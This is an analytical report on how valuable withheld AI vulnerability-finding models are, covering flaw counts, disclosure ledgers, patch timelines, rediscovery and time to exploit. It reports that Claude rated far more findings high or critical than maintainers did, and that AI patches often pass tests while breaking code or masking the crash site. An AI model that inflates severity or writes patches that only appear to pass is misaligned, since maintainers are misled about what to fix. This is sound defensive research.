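### The strongest public models in late 2026

In April, the relevant gap was between Mythos Preview and public models such as Opus 4.6. The leading withheld and public models have both changed since then. Kim and colleagues tested the newer public models on finding flaws in Windows, and Galea Curmi and Wilde tested them on a program that passes requests between applications and AI models. The table shows the results, with costs that include only model fees.

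| Model | Flaws found in Windows | Cost per flaw | Flaws found in the other program, per run | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 | not tested | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 | 76.5 | $1.34 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 | not tested | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | $11 | not tested | |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | $165 | 83 | $1.09 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | $386 | 121 | $0.87 |
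| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | | 95 | $0.87 |

GLM-5.3 found the most flaws of any model in one study and fewer than an eighth as many as GPT-6 Sol in the other, so there is no single next-best model. The Windows test required compiled code, crashes and long experiments, while the second program was available as readable source code. The harness may also have mattered, since Kim and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 in Codex, a coding tool from OpenAI. A firm that writes web software may lose little by falling back on GLM-5.3, but one that has to check compiled drivers could lose a lot.

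The Windows results also weaken Fort's argument that many cheap searches can replace one expensive model. In the last third of their budgets, Grok 4.7 found one additional flaw, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two, and GPT-6 Sol found 43. Weaker models often read the flawed code without reporting the flaw. Kim and colleagues counted 110 cases in which a model found a flaw that was still present in a Windows version released nine months later. In 77 of them, another model had already read the same function but never reported a flaw there.

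Running several different models finds more flaws than running one model for longer, at least on ordinary source code. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of model and harness twice each and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 60% of them in its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. A defender who can combine several public models therefore loses less when a model is withheld than a comparison of two models would suggest.

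Model fees are a poor guide to the full cost of a finding, because someone also has to check the reports. If each check in the Windows study cost $500, a valid flaw would cost about $640 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $630 from GPT-6 Sol, even though the two models' fees differ widely. A valid flaw from Kimi K3 would cost about $1,230, because fewer than half of its reports were valid and new.

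Neither study covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Kim and colleagues mention that OpenAI has used their test for GPT-6.2, so the public baseline may already be higher than the table shows.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence published up to early November and judged systems by how often their reports were correct and how much human help they needed. They found that public and open-weight models had reached expert accuracy in finding flaws on their own, but only restricted models had shown this accuracy on code that experts and automated tools had examined for years. The original lead in exploit writing had nearly disappeared, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on a test with browser flaws.

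The restricted models have improved too. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 has followed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found its 81 high-severity Firefox flaws after Mozilla had searched the browser's code with Mythos Preview, which suggests stronger models still find flaws in code that earlier ones have searched. But some of the 81 may be in newer code, and OpenAI's result does not show how many GPT-6 Sol would have missed.

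### A working figure for N

An analyst can express N as the share of the withheld model's findings that the next-best model would miss on the same budget. For code like curl, which several AI tools have already searched, the share may be close to zero. For Firefox, Mozilla's figures would put it above 90% if Opus 4.6 could find only 22 flaws, but that count is too low because Mozilla later found more with the same model.

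The Windows test gives a rough idea of how much a strong model can add. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, and Opus 5 would have missed 60 of them (52%) even if GPT-6 Sol had found every flaw that Opus 5 found. By the same calculation, the three open-weight models would each have missed at least 84%. This matters to defenders whose security requests the closed models refuse, since they may have only open-weight models left to use.

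These are gaps between public models, and the gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol could be smaller or larger. A reasonable starting assumption is that GPT-6 Sol would miss half of the flaws Mythos 5.2 finds, with a range from 10% to 90% because there is little direct evidence. For Cloudflare's 400 serious findings, that gives an N of about 200, with a range from 40 to 360. Firms with source code and several good public models belong near the bottom of that range, and firms limited to open-weight models and compiled code belong near the top.

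## How long defenders take from a finding to an installed fix

Two terms of the formula depend on what happens after a model finds a flaw: f, the share of the extra flaws that maintainers fix, and u, the share of affected systems whose owners install the fix. The time from finding to installed fix also matters, because attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Most of the evidence on f comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, and most of the evidence on u from a company that scans its customers' machines for unpatched flaws.

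### Anthropic's open-source counts

Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source projects, and it publishes running totals of what becomes of the findings. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models produced candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
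| Maintainers received after such a review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received directly from Anthropic, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Maintainers received in total | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The rows do not follow one group of findings from step to step, so dividing the last number by the first, which gives 1.7%, does not show what share of the models' findings maintainers fix. The 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, because they include 3,225 direct reports that skipped the outside review. Some skipped it because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

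About 4,100 of the confirmed flaws had not been reported through the firms. Some duplicate known flaws or concern code that the maintainer is unlikely to change, but Anthropic still counts them as confirmed. Others were waiting because nobody had had time to report them. The 94% confirmation rate may not apply to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious.

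The pace of patching is easier to interpret than the shares. Anthropic had counted 97 patched flaws by 22 May, 421 by late August and 629 by 2 November, so maintainers patched about three a day in both periods. Between May and November, Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day, and its models added about 90 candidate flaws a day.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates at the pace of its first two months. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. At the pace since May, the roughly 33,000 candidates still unreported in November would take more than four years. Many may turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, which would shorten that time.

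### VulnCheck's audit

Anthropic also publishes a ledger that lists a hash for each finding and its status. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares the ledger with the headline totals and finds that they disagree. The headline total was 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202. The ledger also contained 82 CVEs, while Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger showed as patched, which made Garrity doubt that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real.

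The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that correcting a finding's details creates a new hash and a new entry, and the old entry then counts as withdrawn. However, the same page supports part of the criticism. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore spent time on the same flaw twice. Neither corrections nor duplicates explain the gap between 202 and 421 fixes, which left outsiders unable to check about half of the repairs Anthropic counted.

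Garrity also found that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The outside firms had already noticed the same tendency. According to Anthropic, they agreed with Claude's rating for 1,094 (69%) of the 1,587 real findings it had rated high or critical. An analyst who starts from Claude's ratings should therefore reduce the number of serious flaws by about a third to nearly a half. The inflated ratings also harm maintainers, because someone with fifty reports marked "high" can't tell from the rating which one to fix first.

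The curl project shows how a maintainer's judgment can differ from a model's. Its maintainers received five reports from Mythos Preview, confirmed one as a vulnerability, and classed another as a bug with no effect on security. Five reports on such a well-tested program are weak evidence of the general error rate. The outside firms judge whether a flaw is real, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could reach it and whether the project promised to protect against that kind of attack.

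### Why so few fixes had appeared

In June, Schneier called the data "fishy" because maintainers had patched almost none of the findings. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low patch count. Most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers ship fixes without publishing advisories, so Anthropic has to search their code for the fixes and probably misses some. Volunteers also already had more reports than they could handle.

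The 90-day disclosure window now explains little of the delay. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and the window for the last of these closed in August. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. Counting unannounced fixes or excluding false alarms would raise that share. There may have been many false alarms, because 1,129 of the reports were sent unchecked.

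Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws that already have a patch, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws they knew about, so the typical wait was probably much longer.

Companies that repair their own code work faster than open-source maintainers. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for business customers, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and wait until a volunteer has time. Anthropic did not publish the severity of the flaws or the number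 of customers, so the rate per firm is unknown. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so withholding Mythos did not prevent them from patching at this speed.

### How long vendors take to release a fix

Before AI-found flaws arrived in large numbers, big software companies were fixing reported flaws faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018 (Schoen, 2022). Vendors missed the deadline for only one flaw in 2021, although they needed a two-week extension for 14%. They knew that Google would publish the details whether or not a fix was ready.

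Smaller projects vary more. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. One found that reported flaws in JavaScript packages took an average of 11 days to fix. In Python packages, maintainers fixed 41% of flaws only after the details were public, with a median delay of two months. A broader study of 3,094 flaws found that 26% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure.

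Vendors can patch quickly when attackers are already using a flaw. For such zero-days, *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports a median of 9 days to a patch, a mean of 34 days, and a range of 1 to 834. The mean is higher because about a quarter of the flaws stayed unpatched for more than 30 days. Total exposure should be calculated from the mean. Ten zero-days with a mean of 34 days are open for 340 days in total, while the median would suggest 90. In a second, larger dataset, vendors had patched 71% of zero-days on the day of disclosure. Many vendors announce a zero-day together with its fix, so measuring from the announcement leaves out the time they spent preparing the patch.

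### When repair capacity is full

A vendor can fix one flaw faster by putting others aside, but it can't speed up every fix this way. Sistany argues that repair capacity now limits security more than discovery does, and that cheaper patch writing will not change this by itself. Someone still has to work out which other parts of the product a change affects, test that nothing else breaks, adapt the patch to each supported version, schedule a release and get customers to upgrade. Sistany presents this as an argument rather than a measurement, since no published figures break down the cost of repair, and the argument would fail if writing the patch turned out to be the main cost.

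When a team already knows of more flaws than it can fix, multiplying new findings by f overestimates the additional repairs. Suppose a team can repair 20 flaws a month and learns of 30, so f is two thirds. If a better model finds 10 more, the formula gives about seven additional repairs, but the team still repairs 20 and f falls to one half. The model helps only if the team now repairs more serious flaws than before. If a new finding with an expected loss of $0.8 million replaces one with an expected loss of $0.1 million, the gain is $0.7 million. If the new finding is less serious than everything the team would have fixed anyway, the gain is zero.

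This reasoning applies to additional findings, and Sistany does not dispute that a first scanner is worth having. He also makes an exception for flaws found before a product ships. Those take less work to fix, so finding flaws earlier has the same effect as adding repair staff. A firm that loses access to a strong model while writing new code therefore loses a chance to find flaws when they are easier to fix, even if its queue of old flaws is full.

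Checking reports takes time from the same scarce people. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* notes that Mozilla received 112 reports from the search with Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, about one in five. If each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking cost between $255 and $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. A model that raises fewer false alarms frees some of that time. At one hour per report, 100 hours of checking would confirm about 20 vulnerabilities if one report in five were valid, and 90 if nine in ten were. For a team with a full queue, the time saved may be the larger part of a withheld model's value.

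A backlog of confirmed flaws is a target for thieves, and it also loses value the longer the flaws go unreported. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Maintainers cannot act on these reports until they receive them, and other people keep examining the same code. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Maintainers may have fixed some of these by accident, but they probably fixed others after someone else reported them.

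### Patches written by AI

If models wrote good patches, they could add to defenders' capacity to repair flaws as well as find them. Sistany cites research systems whose patches pass the available tests for more than 80% of the flaws in standard collections. A patch usually passes if it blocks the original attack and the program's existing tests still work. The collections also contain only flaws that someone has already located and can trigger at will, which are the easiest to repair.

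A patch that passes such a test can still be faulty or incomplete. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual review of patches from three automated repair tools that had stopped the known attack. Of the 51 from the paper's own tool, 17 broke something the program was supposed to do, 17 did less than the developer's repair, for example by leaving related errors in place, and 17 were equivalent to the developer's repair. The other two tools produced 23 and 17 acceptable patches, of which five and four were equivalent. If a tool passed the tests on 80 flaws out of 100 and a third of those patches broke something, a maintainer would get about 53 usable drafts and 27 harmful ones that look just as good.

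*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to distrust high scores. On average, 25% of the patches that AI agents wrote for C and C++ programs closely resembled the patch that human developers had already published. This suggests that the agents remembered the published patch, which they could not do for a newly discovered flaw. The agents also often changed the code where the program crashed instead of correcting the mistake that led to the crash, so an attacker may still be able to reach that mistake by another route.

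Human review catches some of this, but reviewers disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. The patches came from older tools and the reviewers did not maintain the programs, so a maintainer reviewing a modern patch may do better. But a draft patch still moves part of the work from writing to reviewing, and the reviewer has to know the code.

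### From a released fix to an installed one

After the release, every owner has to notice and install the patch. Many rely on the US government's National Vulnerability Database to learn how severe a flaw is and which products it affects. The database's analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. They no longer schedule analysis for most entries outside a few priority groups.

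Verizon's yearly report on data breaches tracks how organisations patch the flaws in a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, so owners have more reason to patch these than any others. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed 26% of the catalogue flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Sistany notes that the share they had not touched at all rose from 12% to 16%.

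The typical organisation also had more catalogue flaws to patch, 16 instead of 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% in its previous report. All these data predate the release of Mythos Preview, so the decline in patching had other causes.

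Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records, reports a median of only 9 days. The two medians appear to measure different things. Qualys times each flaw on each machine separately, starting when its scanner detects the flaw, and excludes unpatched machines. Verizon measures the time until a flaw is fully fixed. A company that updates its laptops within a week and its last server after six weeks would be consistent with both medians.

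In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys interprets the records as evidence of a capacity limit. The 9-day median did not change from one year to the next, but the number of flaws to patch across all machines grew by 78%, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Qualys concludes that only automatic patching can close the gap. Qualys sells an automatic patching product, and part of the growth came from scanning more machines, but a steady speed and a growing backlog are what we would expect from a shortage of capacity.

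In June, CISA adapted to the shortage by replacing fixed deadlines for US federal agencies with a ranking, which Sistany describes in detail. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but can leave those in the lowest group until the machine's next major upgrade.

Patching time varies greatly by type of system. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) examined 52 exploited flaws and found that owners patched half of the affected laptops and desktops within 14 days. Patching routers and the software behind large business systems often took months because it requires planned downtime and manual work.

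| Flaw | Affected system | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows printing service | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell | Framework for web applications | 49 | 266 |
| WebLogic (CVE-2023-21839) | Server for business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Routers and switches | 232 | 263 |

Qualys chose these flaws because it knew exactly when attackers had first used them, so they are probably better known than most. ASIS International cites the previous year's Verizon report, in which owners of firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in them, with a median time of 32 days.

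### Turning an installation curve into system-days

System-days show how much opportunity attackers had better than a median does. One system-day is one vulnerable machine for one day, so ten machines that stay unpatched for 30 days add up to 300 system-days. Qualys uses this measure, which it calls "exposure-days", for Follina, a flaw that let attackers take over a computer through a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated roughly 33,000 system-days. About 12,000 of these fell in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw. Another 6,200 fell in the first 23 days after disclosure, and 14,600 came later. A model that had found Follina early enough could have prevented the first 12,000, but the rest depended on how quickly owners installed the patch.

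The table applies the same calculation to the whole CISA catalogue, assuming 1,000 vulnerable machines and using Qualys' figures for the year to October 2025. The total for each period is the average of the shares of machines still vulnerable at its start and end, multiplied by the number of days and by 1,000. This slightly overstates the total, because owners patch fastest at the start of each period.

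| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Open at start | Open at end | System-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 85.8% | 68.1% | 5,400 |
| 7 to 28 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 10,800 |
| 28 to 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 17,500 |
| 91 to 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 15,500 |
| 182 to 364 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 20,400 |
| Total | | | 69,600 |

The average machine was therefore exposed for about 70 days in the year after the listing, although the median for machines that got the patch was 13 days. More than half of the total exposure came after the third month, from the fifth or so of machines that were still unpatched.

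The year before, the total was about 51,000 system-days, so exposure rose by 36%. Over the same two years, the mean time from detection to repair fell from 32 days to 24. That mean covers only patched machines, so it can fall even as the number of unpatched machines grows.

System-days also make it possible to compare different kinds of help. Halving the exposure in the first four weeks would save about 8,100 system-days. Patching half of the machines still open after three months would save about 17,900, which a model that only finds new flaws cannot do. Finding a flaw and releasing its fix 60 days sooner would save at least 54,600, because the 910 machines patched within a year would each get the patch 60 days earlier, though the other 90 would gain nothing.

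However, some of these savings are worth more than others. Most of the 54,600 system-days fall in the period when the flaw is still secret and only an attacker who has found it independently can use it. After publication, anyone can read the description, and the danger of each day depends on the time to exploit. An analyst should therefore multiply the system-days before and after publication by separate attack rates, then add the results.

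### Values for f and u

The curve puts u at 65% after four weeks, 79% after three months and 91% after a year. These values are probably too high for flaws that attackers have not yet used, because owners patch those less urgently, and too low for software that updates itself.

The difference in f between kinds of maintainer is larger than any uncertainty about u. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it attributed to Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. Across the open-source projects that Anthropic searched, maintainers had patched the flaws in 12% of all reports by November. The share was probably between 12% and 39% for reports at least five months old, since maintainers had had more time to act on them than on the average report.

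If volunteers fix 39 of 100 extra findings and owners patch 79% of the affected machines within three months, the protection is equivalent to removing 31 flaws from every affected machine. If volunteers fix only 12, it is equivalent to removing about 9. A company that fixes all 100 achieves the equivalent of removing 79 at the same installation rate, provided that the extra findings do not displace other repairs.

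## How soon attackers reach the same flaws

Fixing a flaw prevents a loss only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. While the flaw is secret, that depends on rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. Once the flaw or its fix is public, attackers know where to look, and the time to exploit matters instead. This is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack.

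### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla's doubts about the value of looking for flaws depend on rediscovery being rare. Rescorla wrote on a mailing list in 2004 that attackers can use a secret bug only if they rediscover it or someone discloses it.

Cramer (2004), a critic on the Bugtraq mailing list, described how Rescorla arrived at a low probability that attackers would find a particular bug. Programs contain between one and ten bugs per hundred lines of code, and people have found only a small part of them. A program of a million lines would have at least 10,000 bugs, though not all of them would be security flaws. If attackers found 100 of the 10,000 at random each year, they would have a 1% chance of finding any particular one that year.

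But people don't search at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on the list that the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had received too little study. If 500 of the 10,000 bugs are of a kind people know how to look for, and these account for 90% of discoveries, attackers who find 100 bugs a year would have an 18% chance of finding any particular one of the 500. Defenders also find mostly bugs of this kind, so attackers would rediscover about 16% of the defenders' findings within a year.

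### Whether the supply of flaws shrinks

In 2004 Rescorla found no clear evidence that fixing flaws reduces the number left. Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined 7.5 years of reports about OpenBSD. They separated old code from new, because a growing program can receive as many reports as ever while its old parts become safer. About the same share of the latest version's lines (61%) and of the reported flaws (62%) dated from before the study period. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment had predicted a faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and later added a note telling readers to use the new result.

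In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so counts of fixes partly measure effort.

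A better tool can find more of the remaining flaws, which is probably why GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 flaws in Firefox after Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview. Rescorla's argument is weaker here than it looks, because defenders only have to remove most of the flaws that attackers can find with the tools they have. Those flaws may run out even if others always remain.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

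In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to the software's developers when the exploits were written. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws each year, which is the best-known low estimate of this rate.

In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports in the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were found at least twice within a year. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* reports that earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%.

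Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study counted. Skilled specialists built the private collection, and they had good reason to keep flaws that others were unlikely to find. Public bug records cover anything outsiders report, including flaws that widely used testing tools can find. Many of the projects that keep these records also pay for reports, which draws people to the same code at the same time.

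Neither study observed attackers directly, and both methods miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could recognise a rediscovery only if it became public, so they could not count a flaw that a spy agency had also found and kept secret. Duplicate reports mostly stop once the maintainer fixes the flaw, so the bug records do not show who would have found it later.

For flaws that survived decades of expert review, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, the RAND figure is probably the better estimate of what people would find without AI. The higher estimate suits popular software that many outsiders test.

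### From a yearly rate to a given delay

If the chance of rediscovery within a year is r, and stays constant over time, the chance within a shorter delay is

1 − (1 − r)^(days/365)

The last column of the table uses a 6.5-month delay because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber skills.

| Chance within a year | 60 days | 90 days | 6.5 months |
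|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 15% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 11.4% |

For a flaw that would cost $50 million if exploited, a 60-day delay therefore costs $0.5 million to $1.8 million on average if everyone who rediscovers it is an attacker. If only one in four is, the delay costs $0.1 million to $0.5 million.

The formula understates the chance of rediscovery during short delays if rediscoveries come in clusters. When a new testing tool appears, many people run it on the same programs within weeks. If the yearly chance of rediscovery were 20% and half of that fell in the first 60 days, the chance for that period would be 10%, instead of the 3.6% the formula gives. The release of a strong AI model could have this effect, since thousands of people can start searching with it on the same day.

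### What AI does to rediscovery

AI can raise the rate of rediscovery by making searches cheaper, and because many searchers use the same few models, which can lead them to the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models would find six published flaws linked to Mythos. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and people checked whether it had named the right location, cause, trigger and likely impact. GPT-5.5 found three of the six for a total of $61, Claude Opus 4.7 found one for $88, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none for $3.50. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 5 of its 18 attempts, so an attacker who searches once may miss a flaw that repeated searches would find.

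The overlap between models is much larger on some programs than on others. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test on readable source code, at least two models found each of 227 flaws, or 86% of the 265 confirmed. The test covered a single program, which every model searched repeatedly. In the Windows tests by Kim and colleagues, models often failed to report a flaw that another model had found, even after reading the function that contained it. Rediscovery is therefore likely to be faster for ordinary web software than for compiled system code.

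There is little direct evidence from real projects. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are 0.7% of the 2,736 entries in its disclosure ledger. But Garrity could check only entries whose details Anthropic had revealed, and did not say how many there were. If Anthropic had revealed details of only the 202 fixed flaws, the share would be 9%. The ledger lists only two duplicates, but Garrity expects more as findings wait, and notes that different researchers now often report the same AI-discovered flaw.

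Strong tools for finding vulnerabilities are also reaching more people. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Since August, anyone has been able to download the model and use it to search for flaws unobserved.

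AI agents can now find an undisclosed flaw from just a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpatched flaw involved, and whose AI agents found it before the public fix. Finding a flaw is harder without a hint, so this case is weak evidence about the ordinary rate of rediscovery. But coordinated disclosure often involves several maintainers and software distributors, any of whom might leak a hint. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that the usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, and that this assumption no longer holds.

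Nobody has yet published a yearly rediscovery rate for the period since Mythos-class models appeared. The older studies suggest about 0.06 to 0.2 rediscoveries per flaw per year. Anyone making an estimate for late 2026 should also test a much higher rate, such as one per year, for software that many AI tools can search.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

There is far more data on what happens after disclosure. VulnCheck, which catalogues flaws that attackers are known to have used, added 495 in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from the publication of a CVE to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23.4% of the flaws on or before the day of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put that share at 29.0% in 2025 and 23.6% in 2024.

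The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) are mixed evidence that attackers sped up, although the shorter median suggests they did. The table's first row includes the few flaws without a published CVE.

| Time from CVE to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
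| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |

The share exploited within a month was almost the same in both periods, at 38% and 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than two years old. Among flaws exploited within a month, more were first attacked after publication and fewer before it, which gives owners who patch at once a slightly better chance of being protected before an attack.

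*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. This is much faster than VulnCheck's 80 days, but the two figures are compatible because Mandiant counts from the patch rather than the CVE, draws on break-ins serious enough for a client to call investigators, and reports a mean. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days even though most of the attacks came after the patch.

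The trend also looks worse for new, serious flaws than for the catalogue as a whole. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or higher that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Counts of published exploit code are a less reliable sign of danger. VulnCheck (2026) found that the number of same-year CVEs with such code was 16.5% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

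### What share of flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published CVEs was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share of flaws that attackers ever exploit is higher, though probably below the 6% ceiling in *Vulnerability Abundance*. The ratio differs from that share because many of the exploited flaws were published years earlier and many of the new ones may be exploited later.

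The ratio fell because disclosures grew faster than attacks. The number of CVEs rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Applying an old exploitation rate to the larger number of disclosures would therefore overestimate the attacks so far.

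Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, and many of the flaws were too recent for later attacks to show up. Garrity concludes that the danger has so far been real but modest. That is fair for published flaws, but it does not show how many of these flaws attackers would have found if defenders had not found them first. Estimating that still requires a rediscovery rate.

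### Fixes that attackers can read before users get them

Many open-source projects write their code in public, so a fix becomes visible as soon as a developer saves it to the shared code. In *Pocevolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,803 CVEs that link to a patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the first patch came before the CVE, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. During that time an attacker who watches the project can see the change, while owners who rely on the CVE list have no warning.

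The mean is so much higher because some gaps are very long. In some of these cases, the developer may have fixed what looked like an ordinary bug and learned only later that it affected security. The sample covers about 7% of all CVEs and leaves out closed-source commercial software.

There is a second delay between when a fix becomes public and when the update containing it ships. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues found a median delay of 19 days for 18 Firefox security fixes (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who update late. This helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the code change alone.

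Such delays used to be safer because turning a fix into an exploit took scarce experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. When Xiao and colleagues tested models at Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit for a Firefox fix in just under an hour, and exploits for eight of the 18 fixes in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, produced exploits for two with its safeguards switched off. The test used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

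Fixes for closed software were only slightly harder to turn into exploits. Given 21 Windows patches, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Press reports of a Windows exploit in 31 minutes refer to its first program that crashed the system, an earlier and easier step. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, so owners who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may now be delaying the wrong ones.

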